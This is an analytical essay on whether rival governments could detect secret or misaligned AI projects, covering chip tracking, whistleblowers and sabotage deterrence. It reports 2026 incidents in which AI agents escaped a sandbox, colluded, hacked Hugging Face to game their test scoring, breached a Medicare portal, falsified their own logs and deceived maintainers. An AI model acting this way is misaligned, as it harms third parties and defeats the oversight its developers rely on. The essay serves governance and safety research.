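The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, ruled out the northern zone because it has too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. They found four buildings elsewhere on the campus with dense cooling equipment and concluded that three were operating. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, colored ghost images of the fans showed that they were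 turning.

The researchers had to guess what was inside the buildings to estimate computing capacity from power. They assumed that Huawei had equipped each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened, and that about a quarter of the racks were empty, the reported average for the surrounding area. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Each 910C does about 76 percent as much work as an H100 from the American company Nvidia, so the site has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s. That is roughly 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

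The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. A training run that would occupy the whole site for 100 days at the central estimate would take 225 days at the low end and 57 days at the high end. A rival could therefore be wrong by months about when the model would be ready, even if it knew exactly what Huawei was training.

Satellite images do not show who is using the chips at Horinger or what they are training. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for both training and running large models, and Cottier and Bye think the campus probably has many kinds of customers. The users of American sites can be uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as a user of the Omaha data center but marks this as speculative. AI companies often rent computing capacity under secret contracts. A government could therefore know about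 every large data center in a rival country and still miss a dangerous project inside one of them.

### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking advanced AI chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Only a few companies can make these chips, so a monitor can follow them from the factory. Tracking would also help if a developer spread its training across several smaller sites.

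A rival can use sales figures to estimate the maximum size of a hidden project, since the project cannot use more chips than the country has obtained. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and that about 11 percent of them were at Horinger by August, leaving about 800,000 elsewhere. Most of those are probably in ordinary data centers, but a secret project could be using a small share without changing the national total.

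The chip tracking that Scher and Thiergart describe requires cooperation, because inspectors would count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure nobody moved them. A rival without that access has to rely on trade records, company statements and its own spies. The US government can ask Nvidia where it sent its chips but cannot ask Huawei, so it loses information as China replaces American chips with its own.

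ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count China's chips from public evidence and argues that without such a count, the U.S. government cannot know how China is using them. Even a perfect count would not be enough to show how they are used, because the same chips can be used to train a new model or answer customers' questions.

### People who could talk

Hundreds of people work on a frontier model. Developers' technical papers name 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The figures are not strictly comparable, because each company decides whom to credit. They probably leave out many people who could reveal something, such as construction crews and suppliers' employees.

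The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. Suppose each person has a 0.5 percent chance of doing so in a given year, an invented figure, and these chances are independent. With 1,254 people, the chance that at least one of them talks is more than 99 percent. With 287 people it is about 76 percent, and with 20 it is less than 10 percent. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government can vet everyone for loyalty and watch them all. Some of the staff may also know too little to be useful to a rival. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, but about 16 years passed before one who understood the program defected.

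Baker and colleagues see three ways to learn from a project's staff: whistleblower programs, interviews and espionage. The first two work best under an agreement that lets inspectors meet employees regularly and ask about a narrow set of violations. Espionage can work without the other side's consent, but third countries have trouble checking what a spy reports. Human sources can also reveal attempts to avoid other kinds of monitoring. For instance, a government that tries to hide a building from satellites has to involve more contractors, any of whom might talk.

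The same work contains a version of the argument for rivals as detectors. Under a treaty between the United States and China, a third country with a weak intelligence service might trust each to catch the other's violations, since each would want the other to comply. That is plausible if there is a treaty to enforce, but without one, neither government has the same reason to tell a third country what it has found.

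Scher suggests rewarding people who report secret AI projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For someone in an authoritarian country, asylum for the whole family might matter more than money. A rival could offer both without waiting for a treaty.

A rival could also track the people most likely to be recruited for a secret project. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so the list would be manageable. If several of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, that would be a clue, as it was when Medvedev's former colleagues disappeared from Soviet journals. However, companies already keep much of their best work secret, so a researcher who stops publishing may not have joined a secret project.

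Automation could make human sources less useful. Frontier companies are trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect. Baker and colleagues caution that fewer people would then know what a project was doing, though they expect some to remain, including managers, data center staff and the people who oversee the AI systems.

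States could require developers to train AIs that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The people running a secret project could leave out that training, but they would then have another violation to hide.

### Research on a few chips

A project can make progress long before it needs a huge data center. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the algorithmic advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these advances with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight H100s draw about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens, while the smallest data center that analysts can reliably spot from space draws more than a thousand times as much. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every eight-H100 cluster.

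This does not mean that a few people with eight chips could secretly build a frontier system, because the other half of the advances took more computing power. The estimate also covers individual advances, while a laboratory may have to try many ideas to find one that works. Practitioners report that ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, and the benefits of some of the most important advances vary with scale. To advance the frontier, a project therefore has to run larger tests, which are easier to detect, though it may already have made much of its progress by then.

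Even the final training may not require one enormous site. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across several data centers with little loss of efficiency. They conclude that a state acting alone can learn the "broad shape" of a rival's AI work, such as how much the rival is investing in computing and power, but cannot reliably learn what the rival is computing. They think a state's own intelligence is most useful for checking whether a rival has declared all its sites, but without an agreement there are no declarations to check.

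A rival might eventually detect a very capable system through unexpected scientific, economic or military successes. Baker and colleagues doubt that outsiders could quickly tell whether AI was responsible. The signs would also appear later if the developer used the system only internally, for example to do more AI research.

### DeepSeek's surprise

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. It performed about as well as the best reasoning model that OpenAI then sold, and American technology shares fell sharply a week later.

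The public evidence that the release of R1 was an intelligence failure is weak, though it is often described as one. AI Frontiers says only that R1 possibly shocked policymakers. It takes its account of their surprise from The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which inferred that the intelligence agencies "had not gone beyond initial research to provide a warning." Policymakers may have been surprised because the agencies collected too little, because analysts misjudged what they had, or because nobody paid attention to a warning. The agencies' assessments from that time would help settle the question, but they are secret.

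The main problem was probably not a lack of information. DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 in November 2024. In December it published V3, the model it built R1 on, with a detailed technical paper. The paper put the cost of V3's final training run at less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. An expert who read it could have expected a strong reasoning model soon. After R1 appeared, many people made the opposite mistake and took the $6 million for the cost of the whole effort.

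DeepSeek surprised Washington even though it had published its work. If it had kept both models secret, outsiders would have had much less information, which makes the case more worrying for anyone hoping to detect a hidden project.

Public tracking of Chinese AI has improved since then. Cottier and Bye searched for AI data centers in China's main computing hubs and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing. The leak gave outsiders a rare look at what a Chinese developer says in private, but Tech Buzz China's analysts still had to check his claims against technical papers, supply-chain data and their own engineering estimates.

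Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the U.S. Commerce Department, published the results of its tests of several DeepSeek models. Such tests can show how advanced a released model is, but they cannot reveal the existence of an unreleased one.

Much less is known about how American intelligence agencies have changed their own collection. ChinaTalk could only hope that the government secretly had a credible estimate of China's computing capacity. Even with better estimates of capacity, China's intentions would remain uncertain. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI and saw AI as a tool for other goals (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). If he is right, a big new data center in China is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence.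 But presumably only a few of those policymakers would know about a secret program.

### Open and closed societies

Chinese intelligence probably has an easier time learning about American projects than American intelligence has learning about Chinese ones. American laboratories have lax security, though AI Frontiers reports some signs of improvement. Leading Chinese companies have close ties to their government, which can also monitor people at home with far fewer legal limits than the American government faces. Those ties and that monitoring make it harder for a foreign service to recruit someone inside a Chinese company.

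Much of what a foreign government might want to know about American data centers is public. Developers have to apply for local permits, which often reveal the number of buildings, the backup generators and the owner. The Federation of American Scientists reports that photographs taken on a flight over xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in the spring of 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, when the company had permits for 15. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra ones. Some information about Chinese data centers is public too. Epoch AI learned from a local government announcement that one of the Horinger buildings was nearly ready.

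This openness weakens the argument for relying on rivals in one respect. China could find out about an American project fairly easily, but so could American reporters, neighbors and employees, who are freer to publish what they know. A foreign rival would add the most in a country where nobody else can speak out, but it also has the most trouble finding out anything there. If the US government moved frontier AI into a secret program, however, American reporters and employees would learn and say much less, and a Chinese spy might be one of the few outsiders who knew.

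The public evidence about Chinese collection mostly concerns theft. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with two Chinese companies. Someone who can copy such files can also learn how advanced a project is, but a government trying to catch up would probably keep quiet about what it learned, as Moscow did about the Manhattan Project.

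### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists hope that rivals can restrain one another by threatening sabotage, without exposing each other's projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because they think superintelligence could give one state lasting dominance. Under MAIM, no government would try to race ahead, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. The sabotage might begin with cyberattacks on data centers and, as Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, could extend to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

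The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War principle that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state would have to use incomplete intelligence to decide when to strike during a rival's gradual progress.

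AI Frontiers argues that the intelligence would not be good enough. Counting chips can miss better algorithms. Progress might also come too suddenly for a rival to notice and respond, and it might take place in many laboratories at once. A state that feared sabotage would have good reason to spread false information that made its project look less advanced.

A government with poor information about a rival's AI project might still attack it. Suppose a state would lose 20 points by failing to stop a real bid for dominance and 1 point by attacking a harmless project. If it thinks the chance of a real bid is *p*, its expected loss is 20 × *p* from waiting and 1 × (1 − *p*) from attacking. Attacking looks better whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. If retaliation raises the loss from a mistaken attack to 10 points, the threshold rises to one in three. These numbers are invented, and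 the example leaves out the chance that an attack on a real bid would fail and the losses it would bring even if it succeeded. But it shows why a government that sees superintelligence as a threat to its existence might attack on weak evidence, and its rival might expect this and attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend the proposal by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. Governments would therefore threaten sabotage even if no one had designed a system for it, and the right measures could make the situation more stable.

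Intelligence agencies spy routinely, so there is little reason to doubt that states would try to watch one another. It is less clear that they would succeed, particularly in China, where American spies have a harder job. The original proposal called for ways to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones and suggested that AI could eventually help with verification. AI Frontiers objects that those tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late.

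MAIM may have some effect even if rivals can't see everything, because a government might hold back if it thought discovery was likely. But a state preparing to sabotage a project would have a strong reason to keep its discovery secret, as Israel did with the Syrian reactor.

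## Whether a rival would notice and reveal a reckless or misaligned project

A rival can learn from cooling towers and chip sales that an AI project exists, but not that managers overruled a safety warning or that a new system cheats on its tests. In 2026 an unusual amount of inside evidence about such failings became public, and as far as outsiders know, no rival government supplied any of it.

### Evidence the developer has missed

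A developer can hold the evidence that its system is misaligned without recognizing it. OpenAI was in this position in 2026, when its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company searched its training records afterward and found that agents had cheated in complex ways more and more often during one training run, and that the training had reinforced the habit. To find these cases, OpenAI had to improve its monitoring software using what it had learned from the attack. A rival that had stolen the same records in June would have had to search a huge archive for behavior nobody had yet described.

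The records can also be false. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had worked out how to falsify the logs of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained falsified passages, all small.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people publish. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models with reduced safeguards could hack. The test ran on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got online and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

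Weeks earlier, in late May, one OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. When agents overloaded an internal service in early July, the leaders who handled the problem did not know about the agents' message board, and the tests resumed. A foreign spy on the team that noticed the messages in May might have known more than OpenAI's security managers.

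Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when its monitoring flagged the intrusion. The company informed the police and, on July 16, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) without knowing whose AI was responsible. According to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19 OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about its own systems. Investigators connected the alert to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

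A Chinese company helped indirectly. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack code. Its staff then turned to GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese developer Z.ai lets anyone download. Hugging Face therefore benefited from there being several developers in several countries, though through a published product rather than espionage.

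Swedish scientists recognized the fallout from Chernobyl and traced it to the Soviet Union within hours. Hugging Face also recognized the intrusion quickly, but it could not trace the source because hackers can route their traffic through other people's computers. OpenAI had to identify itself as the source.

Other developers then came forward. Anthropic revealed three incidents of its own on July 30, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. The timing suggests that the first disclosure encouraged the others, or at least made it harder for these companies to stay silent.

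### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's web portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, on June 19, before the attack on Hugging Face. The public learned of the break-in much later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent, an internal agent without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

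Nobody in the Australian government appears to have noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, after a review covering billions of agent runs, but did not tell the responsible Australian agency until September 10. It then emailed an address for public tips, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

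The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready. The story was public by September 24, about 14 weeks after the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that he complained OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it.

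Australia was the victim and had a professional cybersecurity service and a strong reason to look, but it still depended on the developer to tell it. A rival state that was not attacked would have had even less evidence.

### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in July while measuring how well seven models could hack a simulated network. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found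 no resulting harm.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and contacted others affected. It published its first account on August 4. Some of the agents' activity was public on GitHub, so a foreign service could have read it, but would have had little reason to connect it with a British government laboratory.

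On October 23, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of why the model had behaved this way, alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The AISI researchers reran the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

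A spy who stole such a transcript would therefore have ambiguous evidence, because it would show an attack together with a written claim that the attack was only an exercise. The developer could call this an honest error by a system in an artificial test, and outsiders would need access to the model and further experiments to judge whether that was true.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the public learned |
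|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | By September 24 |
| Hugging Face | Mainly July 8–13 | Hugging Face, that week | July 16, and OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| AISI test | July 25–28 | AISI, July 28 | August 4 |

No public account credits a rival state with discovering or revealing any of the three. A Chinese or Russian service may have known about one of them, but if so it kept quiet.

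### Models that only insiders have seen

The model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no rival could have tested it. Rivals also can't test the unreleased systems that now most worry some developers' staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. The models had been hard to contain or control in tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote out misleading versions of it.

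Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The dispute is very likely real, because so many people described it in the same way. But the sources were unnamed and the article contained no test results, so it does not establish how dangerous the models are. A rival that stole the test results could in principle find out, but anyone with a news subscription could learn of the fear.

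METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

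Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it would also give a rival service that stole the full assessment a reason to keep it for its own country's developers.

Intruders can get into an AI company's internal discussions. Early in 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. According to IT Pro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, partly because the hacker seemed to be a private individual. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, worried that a state such as China could have done the same. The public learned of the breach from the press the following year, and the hacker never exposed anything.

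### What rivals publish now

Governments already publish a good deal about each other's AI. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use by competitors. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in July talks as standard practice.

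Washington had good reasons to make this charge public: doing so protected American companies, supported the view that China was catching up by copying, and probably put few intelligence sources at risk, since a developer can look for suspicious customers in its own records. But the accusation was about where the Chinese companies' abilities came from, and it did not reveal that any of their systems was misaligned or that any of the companies had neglected a safety test.

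American tests of Chinese models come closer to exposing recklessness. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their work. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

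These findings concern real weaknesses, and other researchers can check them because anyone can download the models. They were also useful to the American government, which was promoting American AI abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. A self-interested disclosure can still be accurate, as Moscow's was when it exposed South Africa's test site.

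In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from that month, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

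The essay suggests that people close to the Chinese leadership take loss of control seriously, which a government must do before it will spend effort looking for the danger in a rival's laboratory. The essay also supports Beijing's diplomacy, because a danger common to all countries is a good argument for the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has proposed. But a general warning does not expose a particular project, and by November anyone could read about agents that had escaped their developers' controls. Neither government has yet published intelligence about a specific hidden AI project that was out of control.

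### What a rival would do with proof

If an intelligence service obtained convincing evidence that a foreign developer's unreleased model was misaligned, its government could copy the model, sabotage the project, warn the other side privately or tell the world.

Copying the model is tempting because it may be very capable as well as dangerous, and the thief may think it can correct the fault. Moscow similarly used its knowledge of the Manhattan Project to help build its own bomb. Stealing a misaligned system also adds to the danger, because a second government would then be running it while knowing less than the developers about how it was trained and what went wrong in their tests.

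Sabotage could stop a project faster than publicity, and Israel chose force at Al Kibar for that reason. Sabotage works less well against software. The developer may have other copies, and an attack that disabled its monitoring along with its training computers could leave the system less controlled than before. A developer under attack would also have trouble distinguishing sabotage from misbehavior by its own system.

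A private warning suits misalignment better than it suits any of the other dangers in the historical cases. South Africa's leaders knew what they were building in the desert, but an AI developer may not know that its system is misbehaving, and it can check a rival's warning against its own records. Once OpenAI began investigating the alert of July 19, it needed only about a day to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack. A rival might have prevented the attack by pointing OpenAI to the message board in June.

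The same warning would do little about a reckless developer, who already knows the risk and has decided to accept it. Telling the developer's government might help if the government did not know. If the government was running the project, publicity would be one of the few remaining ways to bring pressure, but a charge of recklessness would be open to dispute. In OpenAI's case, staff saw an alert in June and let the evaluation continue, and the company later conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight," early signals could have led to a faster response. People who agree on those facts could still disagree about whether the decision was reckless or an ordinary misjudgment.

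A calculation with invented numbers shows how a rival might choose. Suppose a private warning would lower the chance of a disaster by 0.4 percentage points, and a public accusation would lower it by 0.5. The rival loses 5 points by giving the warning, because the developer will look for the leak and close it. It loses 9 by making the accusation, because that also starts a quarrel and invites questions about the rival's own laboratories. If the disaster would do the rival 1,000 points of harm, the warning is worth 4 points and the accusation 5. Both are worth less than the rival would lose, so it does better to say nothing. If the disaster would do 2,000 points of harm, the warning yields 8 − 5 = 3 points and the accusation 10 − 9 = 1, so the rival warns privately. A public accusation becomes the best choice only if the disaster would do the rival more than 4,000 points of harm.

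The result depends on how much better publicity works than a private warning. If a public accusation made the developer's government defend the project, the rival would never choose to publish. But as the rival comes to fear a project more, it will probably move from silence to a private warning before it goes to the press.

### The rival compared with other watchers

A rival government has some advantages as a watcher. It has no loyalty to the developer, owns none of its shares and does not rely on it for continued access. It also has a stake in the outcome, because an uncontrolled system can do damage abroad, as the Medicare breach showed on a small scale. If the developer's own government wanted to protect a national champion, a foreign government might be the only one willing to object.

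A rival that builds frontier AI may be reluctant to expose another country's project because it is likely to have the same problems at home. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. If Beijing accused an American laboratory of losing control of its agents, reporters would ask about Chinese laboratories, and an accusation from Washington would raise the same questions about American ones. A state without frontier AI would have less to hide, but it might lack the expertise to interpret what it found.

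People would also have reason to doubt the accusation. Moscow and Washington have both made false charges about biological weapons, and a computer log is easier to forge than a crater or a reactor. The developer could confirm that a stolen log was real but would have little incentive to do so.

Whistleblowers are more believable than a rival intelligence service because they usually suffer for speaking out and their country gains little from it. They also know which documents matter. But each sees only part of the work, and someone who talks to a reporter without documents may convince the public only that staff are worried. Since January 2026, California has protected some safety staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers. An employee in a secret state program, American or Chinese, would have much less protection.

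Independent evaluators can examine evidence that a whistleblower could not carry out of the building. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable. A foreign service with a stolen copy would face the same difficulty and could not ask OpenAI's staff what the records meant.

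Wijk and colleagues had less freedom than a rival would have. Evaluators who need a company's permission cannot investigate one that refuses. OpenAI also set the dates they could study, which excluded most of the earlier warning signs, and could redact anything not already public. It did give them more data when they pointed out gaps, and they said it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they described. They stand by their findings, but acknowledged that they weighed the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

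Laws could remove the need for permission, but existing ones have gaps. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Next Web notes that those duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, so they may not cover the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states told it to preserve its documents, but subpoenas work after an incident has become known. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants a law requiring companies to publish the records of what their agents did and what engineers had asked them to do.

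International inspectors with a right of access would be better placed than any of these watchers to check a rival's suspicion. Like the IAEA, they could follow up an intelligence tip, reading the developer's logs and running their own tests, and then publish only a conclusion. METR's assessment of Anthropic worked roughly like this, except that Anthropic had agreed to it and controlled the redactions. Readers also had to trust METR about evidence they could not see. Many American readers may be willing to do that, but the Chinese government would have less reason to rely on an American nonprofit, and Washington would hardly accept a Chinese one. Both governments would therefore need to trust the inspectors before either could use them to test a charge against the other.
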